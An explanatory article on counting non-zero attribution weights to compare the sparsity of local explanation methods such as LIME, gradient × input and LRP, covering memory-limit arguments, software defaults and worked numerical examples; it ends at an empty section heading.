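# Sparsity of Local Explanations: Counting Non-Zero Attribution Weights to Compare Explanation Methods

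## What a non-zero weight is and why few of them are preferred

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. Local explanations can be rules or similar past cases, for example, but one common form is the attribution vector. This is a list of weights, one per input feature, that show how much each feature counted for or against the output.

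Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application based on ten features of the applicant. Two explanation methods might return the following (invented) weights for this rejection. Negative weights count towards rejection and positive weights towards approval.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Years in current job | +0.12 | +0.10 |
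| Loan amount | 0 | −0.05 |
| Income | 0 | +0.04 |
| Savings | 0 | +0.03 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −0.02 |
| Home ownership | 0 | +0.02 |
| Open accounts | 0 | −0.01 |
| Recent applications | 0 | −0.01 |

The non-zero count is the number of weights in an attribution vector that are not exactly zero. It is 3 for method A and 10 for method B. For a vector w with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the usual notation is

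‖w‖₀ = the number of i with wᵢ ≠ 0.

Mathematicians call this count the L0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm, because doubling every weight would double a true norm but leaves the count unchanged. The count ignores sign and size. Method B puts about four fifths of its total attribution on the same three features as method A, but the weight of −0.01 on open accounts adds as much to the count as the weight of −0.38 on credit history. An explanation with a low count is sparse. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, define sparsity as the number of non-zero coefficients and take it to reflect how concise the explanation is.

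Comparisons of sparsity often include three methods for producing attribution vectors. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) perturbs the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, using its coefficients as the weights. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by the output's rate of change with respect to that feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through a neural network, layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. Researchers have ranked these methods by sparsity in opposite orders, so it matters why having few non-zero weights is considered desirable.

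### The argument from human limits

The case for few non-zero weights is that they make an explanation easier to understand. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) hold that an explanation must take the user's limitations into account. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, they argue, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend why the model made it, "even if individual weights can be inspected". Each weight is easy to read, but it is hard to understand how so many combine. A linear model, though often considered transparent, may therefore be as hard to follow as any other once it has enough terms.

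If people can take in only a few items, and every non-zero weight is an item, then the number of non-zero weights indicates how hard an explanation is to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest this number as a measure of complexity for linear explanations, and LIME users can cap it. Someone comparing two methods can then prefer the one with the lower count.

Nobody can follow five hundred weights, which is a reason to set an upper limit. But it does not show that three weights are easier to understand than six, or that explanations should keep ranking higher as the number falls to one. Ribeiro and colleagues also make the limit depend on the audience, because machine-learning practitioners may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay people may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features.

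Later authors have often filled the gap with a number from psychology. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *SUBPLEX*, want most weights in an attribution vector to be close to zero because human short-term memory holds "not more than seven" items. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, write that humans can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) treats the number of features as "a convenient proxy" for complexity and only conjectures that the memory limit carries over to explanations. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), on explaining models of tabular data by representative examples, calls for studies to establish a counterpart to "Miller's 7 ± 2 rule" for such data.

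### What Miller and Cowan claimed

The seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed several kinds of experiment that produced a number near seven. Listeners naming the pitch of single tones could distinguish about six pitches without error. Viewers shown a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second reported the number correctly up to five or six. People could hear and repeat back a list of about seven items. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat these limits as aspects of one process, and suspected that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

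Seven was a rough figure even for memory alone. Miller describes an experiment by Hayes in which listeners repeated about nine binary digits but only about five one-syllable English words. According to Miller, the number of chunks stays nearly constant, where a chunk is a unit that a person has learned to treat as one. He also describes how Sidney Smith practised recoding binary digits in groups until he could repeat about 40 in a row.

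Because people group information into chunks, it is unclear what counts as one item in an explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who reads them singly and three to someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA. In the loan example, an experienced loan officer might see the debt ratio, missed payments and open accounts as one sign of overborrowing, while the applicant sees three separate problems. The number of non-zero weights would be the same for both readers, but the number of chunks would differ.

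Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, describes Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the underlying capacity at three to five chunks. That figure holds when experimenters keep people from grouping items or refreshing their memory of them. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises later work by Chen and Cowan that fits this. Participants who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. In other conditions the limit depended on the number of words instead, and participants performed similarly on eight single words and on four learned pairs. Psychologists still dispute whether memory has a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes both the slot theory and a rival theory, in which people can store any number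 of items but remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

Neither seven nor four measures how many weights a person can understand on a page. Cowan excludes from the evidence any task in which the display stays visible during recall, since people can then empty their memory and fill it again. An attribution vector on a screen also stays visible. Miller said much the same when a technical editor, whose director had limited the lists in their manuals to seven or at most nine items, wrote to ask for a disclaimer. *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* (Tufte, 2003) reproduces the reply, in which Miller explained that the seven applied to judging simple stimuli and to immediate recall, and that neither "has anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

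Koriche and colleagues cite Miller for a limit of seven items in short-term memory, and other psychological work for a tighter limit of four or five variables whose interactions a person can process. The second limit may suit explanations better, because it is closer to what a reader of an explanation has to do. Reading a list of additive weights takes less than that, though, because each contribution has a meaning on its own and the reader only has to compare them.

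So memory research makes it plausible that very long explanations are hard to use, but it gives no cut-off. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* likewise says that experiments with people are needed to determine how sparse an explanation should be. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites research in which people reported higher satisfaction with explanations that name fewer causes, and gives LIME's sparse attributions as an example of explanations that might benefit. Satisfaction is not the same as understanding, however. Authors who adopt the count as a criterion often assume that it is linked to understanding, and *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) does so explicitly: "It is assumed" that explanations with many features are difficult for the user.

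### Sparse explanations, sparse models and sparse data

The word "sparse" also describes models and data, and neither implies the same thing about an explanation.

A sparse model has few components, for instance few non-zero coefficients in a linear model or few leaves in a decision tree. As Sun and colleagues point out, explanations of such a model are necessarily sparse, since there is little in it to cite. The reverse does not hold. Their example is an applicant whom a bank refuses a large loan for having no credit history. The model may use dozens of features, and the applicant may have a job, a bank account and no criminal record, but the missing history outweighs all of it. They measure this by the smallest number of features that one would have to reset to typical values in order to flip the decision, which here is one. (Their measure counts changes to the input, so it is a relative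 of the non-zero count and not the same quantity.)

The confusion is even easier in neural networks, where "weight" can mean an entry in the attribution vector or a parameter of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses "non-zero weights" to mean parameters when it reports that roughly 15% and 10% of them have a reliable interpretation in two sparse language models, against about 1% in a dense one. Setting most parameters to zero does not necessarily set most attributions to zero. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that sparse parameters lead directly to sparse attributions in single-layer networks under one gradient-based method. The connection was much weaker in their deep image classifiers, where training on deliberately perturbed images produced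 sparser attributions than training with a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero.

Sparse data are inputs in which most feature values are zero. A document recorded as the presence or absence of every word in a large vocabulary is almost all zeros, and so is the financial record of someone with few accounts. A feature value of zero does not show whether the model relied on that feature. In the loan example, a credit history of zero years decides the outcome. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it gives every feature with a value of zero a weight of zero, even if the model relied on it.

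### Ease of reading and faithfulness

A short explanation can still be wrong. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on, and researchers often test it by removing the features that the explanation ranks highest and checking how the output changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that conflating the two is dangerous because an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained to imitate human justifications may write convincing reasons for a model's decision, with no guarantee that the model used any of them.

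The non-zero count concerns only a third property, ease of reading. If method A had put its only non-zero weight on home ownership, and the model ignored that feature, the count would have dropped from 3 to 1 but the explanation would have been false. A vector of ten zeros has the lowest possible count and explains nothing. A linear model over five hundred words has a completely faithful attribution vector, but with up to five hundred non-zero weights, it can be almost unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME with separate terms for how badly the explanation approximates the model near the input and how complex the explanation is.

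Shortening an explanation usually makes it less accurate. Koriche and colleagues give the example of an approved loan. To guarantee the approval, a strict explanation might have to fix six or so conditions, including citizenship, employment and the age of the account. An explanation limited to two conditions might keep only income and the debt-to-income ratio, and 2% of applicants who match on those two would get the opposite decision. Most readers would probably accept that trade, but they need to see the error rate as well as the length to judge it.

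The count is an attractive criterion for comparing methods largely for practical reasons. Attribution vectors can rarely be checked against ground truth, because nobody has a list of the correct weights for a deep network. Experiments with people need participants and a task on which to test them. Tests of faithfulness need further runs of the model. For example, *EVO-LRP* (2025), a study that tunes LRP's settings, masks features and checks whether the output changes in line with their weights. Sparsity needs only the attribution vector. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) computes it for LRP and two other methods from their importance scores alone, using a variant that counts the scores below a series of cut-offs.

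Counting non-zero weights also makes it possible to compare methods whose weights have different units. LIME's weights are regression coefficients and LRP's are portions of an output score, so a weight of 0.2 from one is not comparable with 0.2 from the other, but "three features out of ten" means the same for both. The counts are comparable only if both methods attribute to the same features. For images, LIME usually weights super-pixels, patches of similar adjacent pixels each treated as one feature, so ten super-pixels may cover thousands of pixels that another method would count individually.

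## LIME: a count chosen by the user

LIME could have produced both attribution vectors in the loan example. It might return method A's vector if the user allowed three non-zero weights and method B's if the user allowed ten. Ribeiro and colleagues built this limit into LIME and call it K.

### How LIME fits its weights

LIME only needs to run a model on many inputs, without access to its internals. It first divides the input being explained into interpretable components, which are words for a text and super-pixels for an image. These components can differ from the features the model uses. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but the explanation still refers to the words themselves.

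Suppose a classifier rates the film review "Slow start but wonderful ending" as positive with a probability of 72%. LIME makes variants of the review by removing words. It chooses at random both how many words to remove and which ones, so some variants lose one word and others lose nearly all of them. For images, it greys out super-pixels instead. The classifier then scores every variant. In this example, removing "wonderful" lowers the probability by 40 percentage points, removing "slow" raises it by 25, and the other three words matter much less.

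Variants that resemble the original count for more. If D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and a variant z, the proximity weight of the variant is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model g, which predicts the output of the classifier f by adding up one weight for every component present. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

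L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ records as ones and zeros which components the variant keeps. The weights of g form the attribution vector. Minimising L alone is ordinary weighted least squares, and it would give almost every word a non-zero weight.

### The limit K and its approximation

To keep explanations short, LIME minimises L + Ω(g), where Ω measures how complex g is. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues choose

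Ω(g) = 0 if ‖w‖₀ ≤ K, and ∞ otherwise.

The penalty is infinite for more than K non-zero weights, so the explanation never exceeds that limit. The penalty is the same for any number of weights from one to K. If K is 10 and three words explain almost everything, adding seven more that improve the fit very slightly still improves LIME's objective.

An exact solution would require comparing the possible sets of K features. A text with 200 distinct words has about 22 million billion sets of ten, so Ribeiro and colleagues call the problem intractable and approximate it with K-LASSO. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. When the penalty is very strong, all the weights are zero. As it weakens, features enter the model one after another. This sequence is called the regularization path, and K-LASSO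 uses it to select K features. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones to the selected features by least squares.

Lasso and ridge regression shrink the weights in the film review example differently. For simplicity, suppose that the variants remove each word independently, half of the time. With suitable scaling, the Lasso then subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight, stopping at zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, divides every weight by the same number.

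| Word | Least squares | Lasso (subtracts 0.15) | K-LASSO (K = 2) | Ridge (divides by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| slow | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| but | +0.08 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| ending | +0.03 | 0 | 0 | +0.015 |
| start | +0.01 | 0 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Non-zero count | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A stronger ridge penalty would shrink the weights further without making any of them zero. Ridge regression produces a short explanation only if a separate step selects the features.

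LIME's non-zero count is therefore at most K, and it nearly always equals K when the input has that many components. If a study reports ten non-zero weights for LIME and two hundred for another method, the difference may only reflect the user's choice to set K to 10. Expressing the count as a share of the features does not help, because the share changes with the length of the input. With K at 10, 95% of the weights are zero for a text of 200 words and 50% for a text of 20, although both explanations contain ten words.

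### What the software returns by default

The LIME package for Python does not always follow the 2016 procedure. Its documentation gives 10 as the default K for text and tables. If K is 6 or less, the package uses forward selection, adding one feature at a time. For a larger K, it fits a regression to all the features and keeps those with the highest weights. K-LASSO's selection along the Lasso path is now optional, and the final regression is ridge by default. With the default K, a text with at least ten distinct words therefore gets ten non-zero weights, and an applicant with ten features gets a weight for every feature.

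For images, the default K is 100,000. Few images have that many super-pixels, so the limit rarely has any effect, and ridge regression leaves nearly all weights non-zero. But the display function shows only five super-pixels by default, all favouring the predicted class. One researcher could therefore report a count of five and another a count of a hundred or more for the same explanation.

Other libraries differ. The manual of the R version on CRAN, the archive of R packages, describes the same switch at six features. It also describes an option that ignores the limit and uses every feature. Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, uses ridge regression by default.

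Captum, a library for PyTorch models, has no K in its version of LIME. By default it fits a Lasso with a penalty of 0.01 to only 25 variants, so the count is however many weights the penalty leaves non-zero. Under the same simplifying assumption as before, Captum's Lasso, which comes from scikit-learn, sets a weight to zero if its least-squares value is at most four times the penalty, here 0.04. In the film review this would remove "ending" and "start" and leave a count of 3. If the classifier output a percentage instead of a fraction, every weight would be a hundred times larger and all five would stay non-zero. An older documentation page for Captum's *Lime* gives a default penalty of 1.0. A weight would then have to exceed 4 to stay non-zero, which is impossible when the output is a probability, so the count would be 0.

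| Software | Default limit | Default regression | Non-zero count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME package, text and tables | K = 10 | Ridge on selected features | 10, or all features if there are fewer |
| LIME package, images | K = 100,000 | Ridge | Nearly every super-pixel (five displayed) |
| Captum | None | Lasso, penalty 0.01 | Depends on the penalty and the scale of the output |
| Xplique | None | Ridge | Nearly every super-pixel |

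Even a Lasso does not guarantee zero weights. Captum also offers a Lasso trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the documentation warns that they may not converge to zero. By default, Captum also copies each super-pixel's weight to all of its pixels, so counting the non-zero entries in the output array counts pixels rather than super-pixels.

### Recovering the features a model uses

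If K is too low, an explanation can leave out words the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse logistic regression and decision trees, which are simple enough to read directly. They trained these classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and made sure that neither used more than ten words for any one review. Since they knew which words each prediction depended on, they could measure recall, the share of those words that an explanation included. With K at 10, LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

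The choice of K affects this result because an explanation with K features cannot have a recall above K/m when the prediction depends on m features. With ten true features and K = 5, a perfect method would reach only 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues removed this limit by setting K to the largest number of words that the classifiers could use. Recall also does not penalise irrelevant words. If a prediction depends on four words, an explanation that lists those four and six others still scores 100%.

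The baselines had the same limit of K words. One approximated the classifier with a smoother model and took the K words with the largest gradients. Another picked K words at random. A greedy procedure removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed or it had removed K of them. This procedure did badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. The test compares how well the methods choose up to ten words, but does not measure which method would produce the shortest list without that limit.

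Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) varied K in *Hide&Seek*. They generated data with eleven features, so they knew which features determined each label. In two of their data sets, one feature acts as a switch. The label depends on the switch and two other features when the switch is negative, and on the switch and four others when it is positive, so no single K is right for both cases. The table gives LIME's recall at three values of K, the highest average recall possible at each K, and the recall expected from choosing K of the eleven features at random.

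| K | Highest possible | LIME, first data set | LIME, second data set | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 30% | 27% |

Shortening the explanation from five features to three lowered LIME's recall by at least 20 points and did not improve precision, since about half of the selected features were wrong at every length. LIME was only slightly better than chance here, and the ceiling explains little of that. A likely reason is that the label sometimes depends on the product of two features, which a linear model fits poorly. When the label depended on that product alone, LIME found 19% of the true features even with K set to the correct number, 2. On two data sets without products or a switch, it found 100% and 96% with K = 4. Ribeiro and colleagues knew which words their classifiers used. Here, the true features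 are the ones that generated the labels, and the model being explained may not have used them all, so some of the misses may be the model's errors rather than LIME's.

### The experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on crowd workers, using posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages to online discussion groups. Two classifiers separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One scored higher on the newsgroup posts but relied on words that would not help elsewhere, and it was less accurate on religious web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers saw explanations from both classifiers for six posts, with six words per explanation (K = 6), and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at identifying the better one.

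In a second experiment, K was 10. Workers looked at ten posts and marked words that the worse classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds of this, its accuracy on the web pages had risen.

So people can do useful work with explanations of six or ten words. But neither experiment varied K, and the tasks were too different to compare six words with ten, so the results do not show whether three words would have been better or thirty worse. Ribeiro and colleagues leave comparing values of K to future work.

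### Long documents

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, found that LIME can also list too few words. Ross trained a neural network on the same two newsgroups and compared LIME with input gradients (gradient × input without multiplying by the feature's value). On an ordinary post, LIME gave fewer words, but the two methods closely agreed on the weights and signs of the words they both identified. On very long posts, LIME's explanations were often "overly sparse" and left out many words with significant gradients. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), the paper behind this part of the thesis, also reports that the two methods never disagreed on longer posts, but that gradients may give a fuller picture. Ross judged LIME's omissions by comparison with the gradients, and some of the extra words may have had little effect on the output.

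Ross suggests two causes. First, the user sets the number of features in advance, so a thousand-word post gets no more features than a fifty-word post. Second, LIME draws a fixed number of variants. Ross argues that for a long enough document, these are unlikely to mask every word even once, which makes the explanation more and more random.

The second cause does not quite fit the sampling Ribeiro and colleagues describe. LIME draws the number of words to keep uniformly at random, so variants lack about half the words on average, and each word is missing from roughly 2,500 of 5,000 variants. But a longer document still has more weights to estimate from the same number of variants, so each estimate is noisier. This noise can change which words are in the top K.

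### Which features make the list from run to run

*Green LIME* (2025) explains that LIME samples altered versions of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations unless the user fixes the random seed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, also lists this as a problem. With K fixed, both explanations would have the same number of non-zero weights but could assign them to different features.

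The number of components affects how much LIME's explanations differ between runs. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They set Ω to zero, so every region of the page could keep its weight, and measured how closely the region rankings agreed between runs (1 means identical rankings). Agreement averaged 0.975 when they divided the page into a grid of 16 cells, but 0.432 with Quickshift, a standard superpixel algorithm. When they combined boxes around the text with a grid, agreement fell from 0.843 for a 4 × 4 grid to 0.615 for a 30 × 10 grid.

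How the page was divided also determined whether a short explanation would have included the decisive region. Many of the documents carry an identification code that reveals their class, and classifiers learn to rely on this shortcut. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME ranked the code first in 15 when the regions were text boxes. When Telnoff and colleagues instead used super-pixels from another standard algorithm, SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so an explanation limited to five super-pixels would have omitted it.

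In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose choosing the length of an explanation by how reliably its features stand out from the rest. They ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs from several tabular data sets and estimated the distribution of each feature's weight. Two features count as separated if the overlap between their distributions is at most a tenth of the area the distributions cover together. A list of the top k features passes if every feature on it is separated from every feature left out.

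On data about customers leaving a company, the top six features passed for about 60% of the inputs and the top four for only about 30%. Shortening the list from six to four would therefore often mean cutting it between features that LIME could not reliably distinguish. On data about mobile phone prices, few lists passed at any length. Unlike a default of 10, the test ties the choice of K to the input and the model. But it measures only whether LIME gives consistent results when rerun, and Conti and colleagues point out that a method could be maximally stable with completely unfaithful weights.

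## Gradient × input and LRP: where their zeros come from

Gradient × input and LRP have no equivalent of LIME's K. They calculate a weight for every feature, however many there are, and a weight is exactly zero only if the calculation happens to give zero. This network is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₄)

y = 3h₁ + 5h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input x = (2, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden unit is active, with h₁ = ReLU(1) = 1, and the second is inactive, with h₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output y is 3.

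### Gradient × input

Gradient × input gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ,

where ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with the feature's value. In the example, a small increase in x₁ raises h₁ by the same amount and y by three times as much. It has no effect through h₂, which stays inactive. The gradient is (3, 3, −3, 0), which has three non-zero entries. Multiplying it by the input gives (6, 0, −3, 0), which has two.

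In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to justify multiplying the gradient by the input. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would earn more in the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first will contribute $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Gradient × input gives these contributions.

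In the network example, the weight of x₂ is zero because x₂ itself is zero, although the output is as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The weight of x₄ is zero because the only path from x₄ to the output runs through the inactive h₂. The gradient multiplies the network's parameters along each active path from a feature to the output and adds the products, so a weight can also be zero because positive and negative paths cancel.

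In a large, fully connected network, inactive paths and cancellation rarely produce exact zeros. A pixel may feed hundreds of hidden units, and all of its paths would have to be inactive or cancel exactly. Most exact zeros in such a network come from input features whose value is zero.

Even when an inactive unit causes a zero, the feature may matter. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with two inputs of −1, an inactive ReLU and an output of 0.1. The gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives both inputs zero weight, yet changing both to 0 would activate the unit and raise the output to 0.5. The paper's own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and gives the two inputs weights of about −0.13 and −0.27. Gradient × input has fewer non-zero weights than DeepLIFT, 0 against 2, only because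 it misses this effect.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain image classifiers. LRP sets the output unit's relevance to its score, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.

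Let aⱼ be the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ the parameter on the connection from j to k, and bₖ the bias of unit k, a constant that the network adds to the unit's input. The total input to k is then zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives unit j the relevance

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

In the example, the output's relevance is 3. All of it goes to h₁, since h₂ contributed nothing. The total input to h₁ is 1, made up of 2 from x₁, 0 from x₂ and −1 from x₃. So x₁ receives 2/1 × 3 = 6 and x₃ receives −1/1 × 3 = −3. The result is (6, 0, −3, 0), the same as for gradient × input.

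These weights add up to the output score of 3. Bach and colleagues call this property conservation, meaning that every layer's relevances should have the same total. Conservation does not limit the number of non-zero weights, since (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) also add up to 3. Under LRP-0, conservation holds exactly only without biases, because a bias receives a share bₖ/zₖ of the unit's relevance, and that share never reaches the features.

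LRP-0 is unstable when zₖ is close to zero. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, it passes back 1,000 times its own relevance to one and −999 times to the other. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

With ε = 0.5 in the hidden layer only, the denominator for h₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 and the weights become (4, 0, −2, 0). They now add up to 2 because ε absorbs the rest. Two weights are still non-zero, since dividing a non-zero number by a larger denominator never gives zero.

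The ε-rule can change how concentrated an explanation is, though. With ε = 0.5, a unit with a total input of 10 passes on 95% of its relevance, while one with a total input of 0.1 passes on only 17%. Features that act mainly through weakly active units therefore get smaller weights, but the weights stay non-zero.

The ε rule can even raise the number of non-zero weights. Suppose the output is ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + c), with a = b = 1 and c = 3. The contributions of a through the two hidden units cancel, so LRP-0 gives a, b and c weights of 0, 1 and −3. With ε = 0.5 in the hidden layer, the first unit passes on 80% of its relevance and the second 89%, so the contributions of a no longer cancel and its weight becomes −0.09.

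### Why the counts coincide in ReLU networks

LRP-0 and gradient × input give identical attribution weights in any network of ordinary layers whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues derived it from a more general result. Both proofs include the bias in zₖ and ignore ε.

The proof shows that each unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

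Rₖ = aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ.

This holds for the output unit, whose relevance is y and whose derivative is 1. Now suppose it holds for every unit k in one layer, and consider a unit j in the layer below. If k is active, its activation equals its total input, so aₖ = zₖ and Rₖ/zₖ = ∂y/∂aₖ. Unit j therefore receives aⱼwⱼₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ from k. If k is inactive, its activation and relevance are both zero, so j receives nothing from it. The gradient does not pass through an inactive unit either. Adding up what j receives gives

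Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σ wⱼₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ (over active k) = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where the last step is the chain rule. Repeating the argument down to the input gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is gradient × input.

Since the two vectors are the same, they have the same non-zero count and the same value on any other measure of sparsity. If a study finds that LRP is sparser than gradient × input on a plain ReLU network, the difference must come from the LRP rule, the treatment of biases or some other detail of the set-up. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses this equality to compare DeepLIFT with gradient × input instead of LRP, because LRP lacked a GPU implementation.

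The equality also holds for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations. Both methods assign all of the attribution to the largest activation and none to the others, which creates more exact zeros. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applied LRP to a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The network had 800 filters, each of which scored every pair of consecutive words and kept only its highest score. A word that is in none of the highest-scoring pairs has no path to the output, so its weight is exactly zero.

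### Rules and architectures that break the equality

Many LRP users choose different rules for different layers. The γ-rule multiplies positive parameters by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. The α1β0-rule ignores negative contributions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the γ-rule approaches the α1β0-rule as γ grows. Two other rules, used mainly for the layers nearest the input, ignore the feature values. The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared parameters, and the flat rule divides it equally. Applying each rule between the hidden units and the inputs of the example gives the following weights.

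| Rule | Weights of x₁ to x₄ | Non-zero count |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6, 0, −3, 0 | 2 |
| ε = 0.5 | 4, 0, −2, 0 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | 4, 0, −1, 0 | 2 |
| α1β0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| w² | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Flat | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 4 |

The count for LRP can be anything from 1 to 4 for the same prediction, depending on the rule. The α1β0-rule has the lowest count because it gives zero weight to x₃, which lowered the score. This rule creates fewer zeros in larger networks, since a feature keeps some weight if it contributes positively to even one unit that has relevance.

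Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how far such rules depart from gradient × input. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of chaos. Gradient × input weights had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the ε-rule and the γ-rule, but only 0.68 with those from the α1β0-rule. They applied the γ-rule and the α1β0-rule in just one layer, with the ε-rule everywhere else.

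Other activation functions also break the equality. Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε-rule amounts to gradient × input with each activation function's slope f′(z) replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, they can differ greatly. At z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. They found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoids, and suggested that such large ratios concentrate the attribution on a few features. The explanation then looks sparse because of a numerical problem, even though most of its weights may not be exactly zero.

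Many recent networks use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that outputs small negative values for negative inputs. If h₂ used GELU, it would no longer be fully inactive, and x₄ would get a weight of −0.42 from gradient × input and +0.79 from LRP-0. The count would rise to 3 for both methods, but their weights for x₄ would have opposite signs.

LRP needs extra rules for networks that multiply activations together. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply signals by gates that control how much information passes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) tests four ways to divide the relevance of such a product, using small LSTMs trained to add two numbers in a longer sequence. When the signal took all the relevance, 99.95% of the total landed on those two numbers. An equal split put 54% there, and two proportional rules put only 18%. Gradient × input put 99.7% there. The paper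 also criticises Ancona and colleagues for using ordinary gradients at the gates, which violates conservation, and calls their results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

Transformers contain products too, because each token's representation is partly a weighted average over other tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of LRP for transformers. One treats the weights in this average, the attention weights, as constants. The other, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Ordinary gradient × input differentiates through the attention weights, so in general it matches neither version.

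### The effect of the chosen zero

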